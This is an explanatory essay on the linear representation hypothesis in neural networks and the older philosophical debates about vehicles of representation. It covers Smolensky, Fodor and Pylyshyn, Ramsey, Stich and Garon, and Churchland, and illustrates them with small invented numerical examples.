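# The linear representation hypothesis and the vehicles of representation in neural networks

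## Activation vectors, contents and vehicles

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks, especially language models, represent features of their input as directions in the space of their internal activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the claim its current wording in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count two new papers that used the name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about the underlying question of which numbers in a network, if any, stand for things such as dogs or bridges, under the heading of the vehicles of representation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this debate anticipated the current one in many ways.

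### Units, layers and the residual stream

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing elements, called units or neurons, arranged in a sequence of layers. Each unit holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies every activation in the previous layer by a weight (the strength of the connection), sums the products, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. For a whole layer, this is *a′* = σ(*Wa* + *b*), where *a* lists the activations of the previous layer, *a′* lists those of the current layer, *W* holds the weights, *b* holds the biases, and σ is the nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps until the outputs are good enough. The weights and biases then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

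The list *a′* is the layer's activation vector for that input. If the layer has two units, the vector is a pair of numbers and marks a point on a plane; if it has four thousand, the vector marks a point in a four-thousand-dimensional space. The space of all possible activation vectors of a layer is its activation space. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) call it latent space in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, and in older philosophical writing it is called state space. We can also picture a vector as an arrow from the origin to its point. The vector's direction is the way the arrow points, regardless of its length.

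Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. Each layer then computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Some layers also bring in information from earlier tokens, which is how "bank" comes to mean a riverbank when "mud" and "fish" appear before it. The running vector is called the residual stream, a term Beckmann and Queloz take from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because all layers read from and add to the same vector, a much later layer can use an early layer's result. The study *Talking Heads* found that layers in two language models wrote features into small subspaces of the residual stream (a line or a plane is a subspace), and that later layers read them out.

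### Measuring along a direction

Suppose a very small model has a layer with two units, and four film reviews produce the activations below. The numbers are invented.

| Review | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An accomplished and moving film" | 8 | −1 | 4.0 |
| "loved it, going again tomorrow" | 0 | 5 | 4.0 |
| "A tedious and derivative film" | 7 | −4 | 1.0 |
| "nope, want my money back" | −1 | 2 | 1.0 |

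The last column is a dot product, the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries. For the top row, this is 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × (−1) = 4.0. Because the vector (0.6, 0.8) has length one (0.36 + 0.64 = 1), the dot product measures how far a point lies along that vector's direction.

Neither unit alone separates the good reviews from the bad. Unit 1 is higher for the tedious film (7) than for the one the viewer loved (0), and unit 2 is higher for the refund (2) than for the accomplished film (−1). A weighted sum of the two does separate them, with any threshold between 1 and 4. A linear probe is a weighted sum of this kind whose weights a researcher fits to labelled examples.

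Adding three times the same direction vector, or (1.8, 2.4), to the activations for the tedious film moves them from (7, −4) to (8.8, −1.6). The reading becomes 0.6 × 8.8 + 0.8 × (−1.6) = 4.0, the same as for a good review. Adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output is called steering.

So far, adding the vector has changed only the probe's reading, and the same arithmetic would hold in any network. The effect on the network's output depends on the weights that follow. A unit in the next layer with incoming weights 0.6 and 0.8 computes the same sum as the probe, so the added vector raises its total by 3. For a unit with incoming weights 0.8 and −0.6, the addition contributes 0.8 × 1.8 − 0.6 × 2.4 = 0, so its total doesn't change. If all the later units were like the second, the probe would still sort the reviews perfectly, but the network would not use what the probe reads.

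The hypothesis adds to this geometry the claim that features combine by addition to give the activation vector. In a linear representation, as Elhage and colleagues define it, each feature *i* has its own direction *W*ᵢ, and when several features are present with strengths *x*₁, *x*₂, …, the activation vector is the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …. In the table, let (0.6, 0.8) be the direction for a favourable verdict and (0.8, −0.6) the direction for formal style. The top review has a verdict strength of 4 and a formality strength of 7, so its activation vector is 4 × (0.6, 0.8) + 7 × (0.8, −0.6) = (8, −1). The second has the same verdict strength and a formality strength of −3, which gives (0, 5). Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. Working out from the words whether a review is favourable can take any amount of nonlinear computation.

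What a strength means depends on the feature. For something that comes in degrees, such as loudness, a larger number can mean more of it. For an entity like the Matterhorn, which does not come in degrees, Beckmann and Queloz take the number to reflect how strongly the input evokes the mountain. The linear representation hypothesis also varies in scope. Its strong form covers all the features a network uses and its weak form only some, a distinction that Lee and colleagues credit to Smith (2024). Formal definitions differ over whether a direction must support reading, steering or both.

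### Content and vehicle

A driver can learn that a bridge is closed from a printed notice or from the radio. The notice is ink on paper and the broadcast is vibrating air, but they have the same content, meaning what they are about. The ink and the vibrations are vehicles, the physical items that carry the content. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, starts from the same distinction and stresses that vehicles are ordinary things with causes and effects, which also happen to be true or false. The same vehicle can also carry different contents; for example, the letters g-i-f-t mean a present to an English reader and poison to a German one.

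Content and vehicle can also be separated in neural networks. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, researchers found a direction along which activations are high when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input is a picture or text in English or another language. The bridge is the content, and the vehicle is the direction, which someone could write down as a list of numbers without knowing about the bridge.

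Writers on neural networks often use "feature" for both contents and vehicles. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay addressed to interpretability researchers, collects examples. In one influential paper, features are "connected by weights", which places them inside the network, but the same paper also describes neurons "recognizing dog related features", which are features of the dog. Authors who place features inside the model also disagree about what they are. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that the word is used for single neurons, linear directions and components of circuits. This ambiguity matters for the hypothesis because if "feature" just means a direction in activation space, then "features are directions" is true by definition and no experiment could test it. It is a claim about networks only if a feature is something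 in the input, such as a favourable verdict, and the direction is proposed as its vehicle.

"Representation" is also used loosely for any activation pattern in the middle of a network, whether or not it stands for anything. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several disciplines use the word, reserves the neutral term "internal state" for something that may or may not be a representation.

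### Which items, and when are two the same?

A theory of vehicles has to specify both which items in a network carry content and when two items count as the same vehicle. Answering one question does not settle the other, as Mace shows for brains in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*. A neuroscientist may wonder whether the vehicle is a single spike of a neuron, a train of spikes or the rate of firing. Even if it is the rate, the neuroscientist still has to decide how close two rates must be to count as the same vehicle on two occasions, or in two animals. Mace argues that researchers average and smooth their data until the patterns match, which works well enough for their experiments but does not show that the vehicles are real. In artificial networks, every activation can be inspected, which removes much of the difficulty of measurement but leaves open which differences between activations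 matter.

In the review table, the accomplished film gives (8, −1) and the film the viewer loved gives (0, 5). The layer holds either one vehicle on both occasions or two different ones, depending on what sort of thing a vehicle is, and the literature offers at least six candidates.

| Candidate | In the two-unit layer | Two reviews share a vehicle when |
|---|---|---|
| Single unit | the activation of unit 1, or of unit 2 | that unit is equally active for both |
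| Whole pattern | the pair (8, −1) | both numbers match |
| Weights | the connections into and out of the layer | always, until further training changes the weights |
| Cluster or region | a patch of the plane where the vectors of similar inputs gather | both points fall inside the patch |
| Direction | (0.6, 0.8) | both points lie equally far along it |
| Curved surface | a circle or other curve in the plane | both points sit at the same place on the curve |

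On the first two candidates, the two good reviews have different vehicles. On the direction view, they share a vehicle at the same strength and differ in another vehicle, the one for formality. If the vehicles are clusters, as Shea proposed in earlier work, the reviews share one only if a single cluster contains both points. Weights do not vary with the input, so they cannot indicate that a particular review is favourable. They are better suited to carrying what the network has learned permanently, and Beckmann and Queloz hold that a feature, strictly speaking, resides in the weights and biases, which dispose the network to activate as it does. Curved surfaces are candidates because experimenters have found that the activations for some inputs, such as the days of the week, are arranged in a circle.

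The linear representation hypothesis therefore answers both halves of an old question. It holds that directions carry content, and that two activation vectors contain the same vehicle to the same degree when they lie equally far along the same direction. A direction can be a single unit. Unit 1, for example, is the direction (1, 0), and Elhage and colleagues count units with a clear meaning as instances of the hypothesis. But the hypothesis holds that units need not be special, and in the residual stream there is a mathematical reason to think they are not. If we apply any invertible linear transformation to the vectors and undo it in the weights that read them, the network behaves exactly as before, but its individual units do entirely different things. This changes where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which somewhat favours features that line up with units.

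*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a case where the choice between units and directions mattered in practice. Researchers had trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (for example, whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both). They looked inside it for the obvious procedure, which is to compare the members of each pair and then compare the two results. No set of units corresponded to the intermediate results. The researchers found the procedure once they rotated the activation space of a hidden layer, which amounts to choosing new directions as axes.

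### Identifying a vehicle without its content

Suppose we explain why the small model recommended a film by saying that its representation of a favourable verdict was active. This explains something only if we can identify the active state without calling it "the one that represents a favourable verdict". Rupert (1998), in *On the relationship between naturalistic semantics and individuation criteria for terms*, makes the point about theories of content in general. Such a theory should explain what makes an item represent what it does, so it begs the question if it identifies the item by what it represents.

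There is also a causal reason. The weights of the next layer multiply 8 by 0.6 and −1 by 0.8, and the products are the same whatever the 8 and the −1 stand for. Shea concludes that a complete causal account of such a system, from input to output, need not mention content. Content is used to explain how the system performs in its environment, in this case why these multiplications result in sensible advice about films. For contents to explain this, they must attach to items already in the causal account.

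To explain error, we also need to identify the vehicle independently of what it represents. A sarcastic "Oh, a masterpiece" might well produce a reading of 4.0. If the vehicle is the direction (0.6, 0.8), we can say that the network has misrepresented the review and trace how the mistake affects later processing. If we instead defined the vehicle as whatever state accompanies favourable reviews, the state that accompanies the sarcastic review would not count as a vehicle, so it could not misrepresent anything. Content alone also can't explain some differences in behaviour. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* uses the case of Lois Lane, whose separate concepts of Superman and Clark Kent refer to the same man but lead her to act quite differently. The concepts must therefore differ in something other than the man they refer to.

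A linear probe is consistent with the rule, even though a researcher uses labels such as "favourable" to find the direction. The labels only guide the search, which returns a list of numbers. Anyone can use those numbers to locate the direction in the network again without the labels.

A more contentious question is whether a system's surroundings can help determine what counts as a vehicle. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that local properties alone individuate the states of a computing system. Shea disagrees, and imagines a machine with an input screen in two sections, each showing some blobs. The machine cuts each blob in the first section into as many pieces as there are blobs in the second, cuts each blob in the second into as many pieces as there are blobs in the first, and then merges the pieces in pairs. Given two blobs with a total area of 10 and three blobs with a total area of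 12, it returns six blobs with a total area of 22, so it has both multiplied two by three and added 10 and 12. If the machine is used to teach children multiplication, its vehicles are numbers of blobs, and a slight difference in area doesn't change which vehicle is present. If it is used to estimate how much ink a print will need, its vehicles are areas, and every slight difference matters. Both ways of grouping the machine's states are real and can be described without mentioning content, but which one picks out the vehicles depends on the task.

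Shea admits that the machine is contrived, but the two-unit layer is in a similar position. It contains infinitely many directions, each as easy to write down as (0.6, 0.8). We need facts about the later weights and the film reviews to single out that one as a vehicle.

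## Single units or whole patterns: the dispute of 1986 to 1991

Connectionism models the mind with neural networks instead of programs that manipulate symbols. When it revived in the 1980s, the main candidates for the vehicle of representation were the single unit and the whole pattern of activity. In a localist network, the modeller gives each concept its own unit, such as one for dogs and another for bridges. In a distributed network, each concept has a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts.

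If no unit stands for dogs, what do the units stand for? A common answer was that each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) stands for a small property, called a microfeature, and a pattern stands for the combination of its microfeatures. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) places concepts and "subsymbols" at different levels. Concepts that people consciously use, such as coffee, correspond to patterns, while the activity of one unit is a subsymbol with a finer-grained meaning. On this view, both units and patterns are vehicles, and the content of a pattern depends on the contents of its units.

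Training doesn't guarantee that hidden units will divide up the world this way. It compares the network's outputs with the correct ones and never specifies what a hidden unit's activation should be, so a hidden unit may not match any property we could name. Neither unit in the film-review layer matched one. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, treated the "microfeatural assumption" as part of a bad theory of how to divide a network's states into vehicles.

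### Units and patterns as coordinates

In "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models," a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), Smolensky asked how a description of a network in terms of units relates to one in terms of patterns. The answer depends on whether the network is purely linear, meaning that each unit's activation is the weighted sum of its inputs. If it is, we can describe every state, without losing information, by how much of each pattern it contains.

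In the film-review layer, the first good review's activations, (8, −1), amounted to a verdict strength of 4 along (0.6, 0.8) and a formality strength of 7 along (0.8, −0.6). Suppose the next layer is linear and computes

- new unit 1 = 1.36 × unit 1 + 0.48 × unit 2
- new unit 2 = 0.48 × unit 1 + 1.64 × unit 2

This step takes (8, −1) to (10.4, 2.2). In terms of patterns, it doubles the verdict strength from 4 to 8 and leaves the formality strength at 7. The two descriptions agree, since 8 × (0.6, 0.8) + 7 × (0.8, −0.6) = (10.4, 2.2).

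In general, if the columns of a matrix *P* are the patterns, then *u* = *Pp* converts pattern strengths *p* into unit activations *u*. A linear layer *u′* = *Wu* becomes *p′* = (*P*⁻¹*WP*)*p*, which is again a set of weighted sums, with different weights. The conversion requires as many patterns as units, and no pattern may be a weighted sum of the others. Any set of patterns that meets these conditions describes the layer as exactly as the units do, though some descriptions may be tidier than others.

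Now suppose the layer turns negative activations into zero. The activations (8, −1) become (8, 0), which raises the verdict strength from 4 to 4.8 and lowers the formality strength from 7 to 6.4. The other good review, (0, 5), also has a verdict strength of 4, but it has no negative activations, so nothing changes. We therefore can't work out the new verdict strength from the old one without also knowing the formality. Units have a special status in a nonlinear network because each unit's new activation depends only on its own old one.

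Purely linear networks can compute little, so almost every network of interest is nonlinear. Smolensky still expected the laws for patterns to approximate the laws for units. In most networks, which he called quasi-linear, the nonlinear function comes only after the weighted sum, and the network's knowledge of its task is in the weights of that sum. This makes an approximation plausible but does not determine how large the error will be. In the example, the error is a fifth of the verdict strength for one review and zero for the other.

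### Coffee with and without the cup

A different problem is how to find the pattern for a concept. In a debate at the 1984 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism, suggested getting the representation of coffee by subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee. Smolensky tried this on an imagined layer whose units stand for properties such as "hot liquid", "burnt odour" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain". He chose properties that are easy to name, although he thought real subsymbols would be finer-grained.

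The table simplifies his example and adds an invented comparison with a tin of ground coffee. A 1 means that the unit is active.

| Unit | Cup with coffee | Cup without | Difference | Tin with coffee | Tin without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown powder touching metal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
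| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction removes the cup, but the remaining vector represents coffee as it is in a cup, hot and in contact with porcelain. Starting from the tin gives a different vector, and Smolensky notes that a tree or a man with coffee would give others. He compares these vectors to members of a family, who resemble each other without being identical.

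Smolensky concluded that such a pattern differs from the phrase "cup with coffee" in two ways. It divides only approximately into a coffee part and a cup part, because "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to the two together. And the coffee part changes with its surroundings, whereas the word "coffee" is the same in every phrase. The context of a symbol in a symbolic system consists of the other symbols around it, but in a distributed network it is also inside the symbol, in the activations that make it up. Smolensky thought the coffee vectors had enough in common for later processing to treat them alike.

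If coffee had a single direction, and cups and tins only added their own vectors, both subtractions would give the same vector. They don't, so the example conflicts with a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. A weaker form allows a shared direction, here the burnt odour, plus a remainder that varies with context. Smolensky's network was imaginary, so his example can't show which form describes trained networks. Researchers later did similar subtractions with the vectors that trained networks assign to words.

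### Constituents that are present whenever the whole is

Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism on different grounds in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They started from what they called the systematicity of thought: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The classical view, on which the mind manipulates symbols, explains this easily. Both thoughts are complex symbols built from the same simpler symbols in a different order, so a system that can build one can build the other.

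The explanation requires the simpler symbols to be literal parts of the complex one. According to *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, the parts may be side by side, like the words of a written sentence, or follow each other in time, like those of a spoken one. The content of the whole must also depend on the contents of the parts and on their arrangement. A network can't represent that John loves Mary just by activating its units for John, loving and Mary together, because the same units would be active if it represented that Mary loves John.

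Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionists face a dilemma. If their networks have no constituents of this kind, connectionists can't explain systematicity. If the networks do have such constituents, connectionists have just built a classical machine out of units and weights, and connectionism adds nothing to the theory of thinking.

Smolensky replied that the argument applied only to networks with a unit for each whole item, since a distributed pattern has constituents, as the pattern for a cup of coffee contains a pattern for coffee. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990), Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that a constituent whose form varies with its context cannot explain systematicity. The classical explanation requires the same constituent to appear in each of the related thoughts.

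Smolensky (1990) also proposed a scheme in which the same item does appear. He wanted networks to have the power of symbolic computation without its brittleness, so he represented a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. The network has one vector for each role and one for each filler. To bind a filler to a role, it multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives their tensor product. It then adds up the products for all the roles.

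Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved (0.8, −0.6). To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out the verb. Each binding fills a square of four units:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover, row 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| John as lover, row 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mary as beloved, row 1 | 2.4 | −1.8 |
| Mary as beloved, row 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
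| Sum, row 1 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Sum, row 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The network holds only the sum. To find out who the lover is, we take the dot product of each row with the lover vector. The first row gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1 and the second gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the answer is (1, 2), or John. The beloved vector gives (3, 1), or Mary. If we swap the two people, the rows of the sum become (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4), so the two thoughts have different representations. If we had just added the vectors for John and Mary, we would have got (4, 3) in both cases.

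The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are perpendicular. The scheme needs large layers, because the number of units is the number of components in a filler vector times the number in a role vector, and nesting roles within roles multiplies that number again. It is also linear in the sense of the linear representation hypothesis. "John as lover" has its own direction in the four-dimensional activation space, (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6), and the whole thought is a sum of such vectors.

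Whether this gave Fodor and Pylyshyn what they wanted depends on what counts as a constituent. In *Compositionality: A Connectionist Variation on a Classical Theme* (1990), Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality that Fodor and Pylyshyn had treated as one. A scheme has concatenative compositionality if the parts are present whenever the whole is, as words are in a written sentence. It has functional compositionality if general, reliable procedures can build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from the whole.

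A simple arithmetic code can be functionally compositional without being concatenatively compositional. Let John be 1 and Mary 3, and write "John loves Mary" as 2¹ × 3³ = 54 and "Mary loves John" as 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Factorising 54 recovers the parts, but the numeral contains neither a 1 nor a 3. Tensor products are functionally compositional in the same way. Van Gelder concluded that Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma left out a possibility, because a network could have structured representations without being a classical machine.

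Fodor and McLaughlin replied that functional compositionality is too weak. When a classical machine writes down a complex symbol, it also writes down the parts, so the parts can cause what happens next. When a network produces the sum of two tensor products, it doesn't separately produce the products, so they can't cause anything. They added that Smolensky needed to explain why thinkers are always systematic, but had at most shown how a network could be.

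Fodor and McLaughlin are right that the parts are not present separately. Of the four activations 3, −1, 2 and 1, none belongs to John alone. But the parts can still play a causal role. If a later unit receives the first row with weights 0.6 and 0.8, its input is 1, the first number in John's vector. That input stays the same if we replace Mary with someone else, but changes if we replace John with someone whose first number is different. The unit therefore responds only to who the lover is. In a classical computer, too, the physical causes are voltages, and a symbol has a causal role because the machine's behaviour varies with it.

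A network can even operate on the parts without first extracting them. In later work, Smolensky described functions that a network computes in one parallel step by applying a linear transformation to the activations that encode a symbol structure. One such function swaps lover and beloved. Replacing each row (*a*, *b*) with (0.96*a* + 0.28*b*, 0.28*a* − 0.96*b*) turns the rows (3, −1) and (2, 1) into (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4), which is the pattern for "Mary loves John". The same four weights work for any two people.

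The causal objection still applies in a restricted form. As with the directions in the film-review layer, the division into John and Mary comes from the weights that read the four activations, not from the activations themselves. If a network's later weights ignored the roles, the two parts would exist only in the mathematician's description, and Fodor and McLaughlin would be right about that network.

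Their demand to explain why thinkers are always systematic applies to symbol systems as well as networks. An engineer could build a tensor product network that only ever represents John as the lover, and a programmer could write a symbol system whose grammar allows "John loves Mary" but forbids "Mary loves John". Both views need a further explanation of how thinkers come to have their rules or weights.

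Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, questions whether systematic thought requires structured vehicles at all. Hurley argues that systematicity is a feature of what people can think, and so of contents. Requiring the same structure in the vehicles seems to confuse the two, as if a representation of something red had to be red. Hurley imagines two apparent thinkers. Mycroft has sentence-like states in his head because a Martian philosopher programmed his brain, and he does most of his thinking from an armchair. Marlowe has only a neural network with no such structure, but he grew up among speakers and talks with them constantly. Hurley thinks Marlowe has the stronger claim to be a genuine thinker, and suggests that the structure of the language around him can help explain why his thoughts are systematic.

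This undermines the argument that thought must by its nature have sentence-like vehicles. Whether thought does have them remains open, and Hurley regards this as an empirical question. A structured environment also does not by itself explain how Marlowe's network replies sensibly to a new sentence. We would have to look at the network's activations and weights to explain that.

### Seventeen propositions in one set of weights

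Thinking that John loves Mary is a passing event, but a belief can last for years. If networks keep what they have learned in their weights, we would expect to find the vehicles of lasting beliefs there. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that the weights may contain no such vehicles. They concluded that if connectionist models of a certain kind are right about human memory, beliefs do not exist, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston (the substance that chemists once thought burning things released).

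They took everyday psychology to treat beliefs as separate states, each with a content and each able to cause other states or behaviour. Someone can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs can also be active or idle. For example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough, and we assume there is a fact about which one he used.

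Ramsey and colleagues built two networks to show that a network might have no such facts. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each sentence as 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for what it has. "Dogs have fur", for example, was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence was in the training set.

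Because each answer involves many weights and each weight contributes to many answers, Ramsey and colleagues held that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition played a part in an answer. They also trained Network B on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a conventional memory model, the added sentence would be a separate item that a researcher could find and delete. The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no part of the difference corresponded to the new sentence.

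An obvious reply is that the propositions might have separate vehicles that are hard to see. A computer can scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, yet someone who knows the system can delete that sentence and leave the others alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule this out for networks, and that finding such vehicles would seriously undermine their argument. They thought their critics had to show that such vehicles were likely. Their own evidence was roughly an inspection of the weights by eye, which is weak evidence either way.

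Other critics, including Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, looked for the vehicles in activations. For "Dogs have fur", the hidden units of Network A produced the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12), which marks a point in a four-dimensional activation space. Each sentence has its own point, so the point could be the vehicle. Ramsey and colleagues answered that activations don't last long enough to be beliefs. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they weren't thinking about it, but a network can have only one activation pattern at a time.

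This answer counts against treating activation patterns as lasting beliefs, but it is less relevant to passing thoughts than it may seem. A layer has one pattern at a time, but that pattern can contain several vehicles. The activations (8, −1) contained both a favourable verdict and a formal style. Clouseau's thoughts about the hotel and the train could likewise be two vectors in one sum, and he would use whichever one the later weights read.

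Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that the lasting belief might be a disposition, namely the network's tendency to produce a certain pattern when it receives a certain sentence. A network can have many such tendencies at once, even when it is not exercising them, just as a sugar cube is soluble while dry. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that these tendencies last, but denied that they are separate causes. The same weights underlie all of them, so there is no obvious sense in which the tendency for the train sentence could have an effect while the one for the hotel sentence has none.

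That is a fair description of Network A, which goes from a sentence to a verdict in a single pass. But the network never infers one proposition from another, so it can't show what happens in a system that does. If a network first produced an activation representing that the hotel was closed and then used it to reach a conclusion about the butler, an experimenter could remove that activation and see whether the conclusion changed.

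Even if the argument about the weights succeeds, it may not follow that beliefs don't exist. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that quantum physics does not vindicate our everyday picture of tables and chairs, yet nobody concludes that they don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues thought beliefs were more like phlogiston than like tables, but they admitted that they had no precise test for this and that the conclusion was a matter of judgement.

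Ramsey and colleagues had a second argument, which Fodor had suggested to them. Everyday psychology treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group, about whom we can make general predictions. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, as would any number of others trained on a few more or fewer sentences, but Ramsey and colleagues could find nothing in common in the units and weights of these networks.

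The networks that accept "Dogs have fur" have at least one thing in common. In each, the output unit takes a weighted sum of the four hidden activations, so its answer depends on how far the hidden pattern lies along one direction, and the pattern for "Dogs have fur" falls on the "true" side. But that direction is a vehicle for truth in general, not for the belief about dogs. It is also a different list of numbers in each network, so we can match the directions only by what they do.

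## Sameness of content across networks: Churchland against Fodor and Lepore, 1989 to 2000

Two people can share the belief that dogs have fur even though their brains differ in how many neurons they have and how those neurons connect. A theory of content has to explain what the two people share. Ramsey and colleagues found no answer in the weights of their two networks, but the philosopher Paul Churchland thought there was one in activation space. Laakso and Cottrell (2012), in *Churchland on Connectionism*, date his role as connectionism's ambassador to philosophy from a 1986 paper, which he reprinted in *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989).

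### Content as position

Churchland's theory, which Jerry Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore called state space semantics, holds that the content of an activation vector depends on its position in activation space, and that vectors close together have similar contents. He illustrated this with a three-dimensional space in which each face is a point and one axis might represent the width of the nose. He used three dimensions only because they are easy to draw, and thought that people probably use at least twenty. A category is a region of the space with its typical members near the middle, so McCauley calls the theory a "prototype activation model" in *Brainwork*, a review of Churchland's book.

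Churchland could cite a real network, NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had trained to pronounce English text. They recorded its hidden activations and repeatedly grouped the nearest patterns together. The hard "c" ended up beside "k", and the highest-level grouping separated the vowels from the consonants. The theory also fits several findings about people, for example that they largely agree about which things are similar and that they recognise a word faster if they have just seen a related one.

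These findings support the claim that distances in activation space track similarities of content. Churchland's theory also requires positions in that space to determine contents in more than one individual.

### The objection from dimensions

Fodor and Lepore attacked the theory in *Holism* (1992). The argument has five steps:

1. According to Churchland, two concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same space.
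2. To compare your concepts with mine, we therefore need to know whether your space is the same as mine.
3. Two spaces are the same only if their dimensions are the same. Because the dimensions are supposed to locate contents, they must have the same meaning. Having equally many is not enough.
4. But "your first dimension and my first dimension both mean nose width" is a claim about sameness of content.
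5. The theory therefore assumes the relation that it was supposed to explain.

Fodor and Lepore called the result "just the old semantic identity problem back again". Suppose we each represent a face with the coordinates (3, 5, 2), but the first axis measures nose width in your space and the person's weight in mine. The same coordinates then represent different faces, and distances in my space don't predict which faces look alike.

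In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore consider how Churchland could explain what gives the axes their meanings. If an axis also gets its content from its position in a space, the axes of that space need content too, which leads to a regress. If the redness axis means red because red things cause high values on it, the regress stops, but then the concept of a dog could also get its content directly from being caused by dogs, and its position would be irrelevant. Fodor and Lepore suspect that Churchland is tacitly assuming that all the axes stand for sensory properties, which they regard as a revival of an implausible empiricism.

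Even if the axes had clear meanings, different people would have different axes. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska has a position on an axis that I lack, and the theory doesn't specify how much this matters. We might also share an axis but weight it differently. For example, I might think that being well read is important for philosophers but not for engineers, while you think the opposite.

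Fodor and Lepore concluded that the theory leads to semantic holism, the view that the content of each thought a person has depends on the contents of all their other thoughts. If holism is true, any difference between two people's beliefs would give all their thoughts different contents. Fodor and Lepore thought this would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible.

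The third step is the weakest. It works for the space of faces, where each axis has a label, but the axes of a hidden layer are its units, and we have seen that a hidden unit need not stand for any property we could name. If the axes have no meanings, two networks can't differ in what their axes mean. But Churchland would then need a way to compare positions without relying on axes.

### From positions to distances

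He proposed one in 1998, in an article subtitled "The Fodor-Lepore Challenge Answered". He compared the relations among the points in each space instead of their positions. If one map of a region has north at the top and another has it on the right, the towns have different coordinates on the two maps, but we can see that both show the same region because the distances between the towns match. The two spaces can also have different numbers of dimensions. If a space of ten dimensions and a space of fifty each contain a solid of the same shape, Churchland argued, each also contains a flat subspace with just enough dimensions to hold that solid, and we can compare the solids within those subspaces.

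Here are the activations of two invented networks, one with two hidden units and one with three, for the same three colour samples.

| Input | Network with two units | Network with three units |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 1) | (2, 1, 5) |
| Orange | (4, 1) | (3, 3, 7) |
| Blue | (1, 7) | (6, 3, 1) |

None of the three units in the wider network behaves like either of the two in the narrower one. To compare the networks, we calculate the distance between each pair of points by squaring the differences between their coordinates, adding the squares and taking the square root. For red and orange in the wider network, the coordinates differ by 1, 2 and 2, so the distance is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3.

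| Pair | Two units | Three units |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | √(3² + 0²) = 3 | √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3 |
| Red and blue | √(0² + 6²) = 6 | √(4² + 2² + 4²) = 6 |
| Orange and blue | √(3² + 6²) = 6.7 | √(3² + 0² + 6²) = 6.7 |

The two networks place the colours at the corners of the same triangle. We have established this without asking what any unit means.

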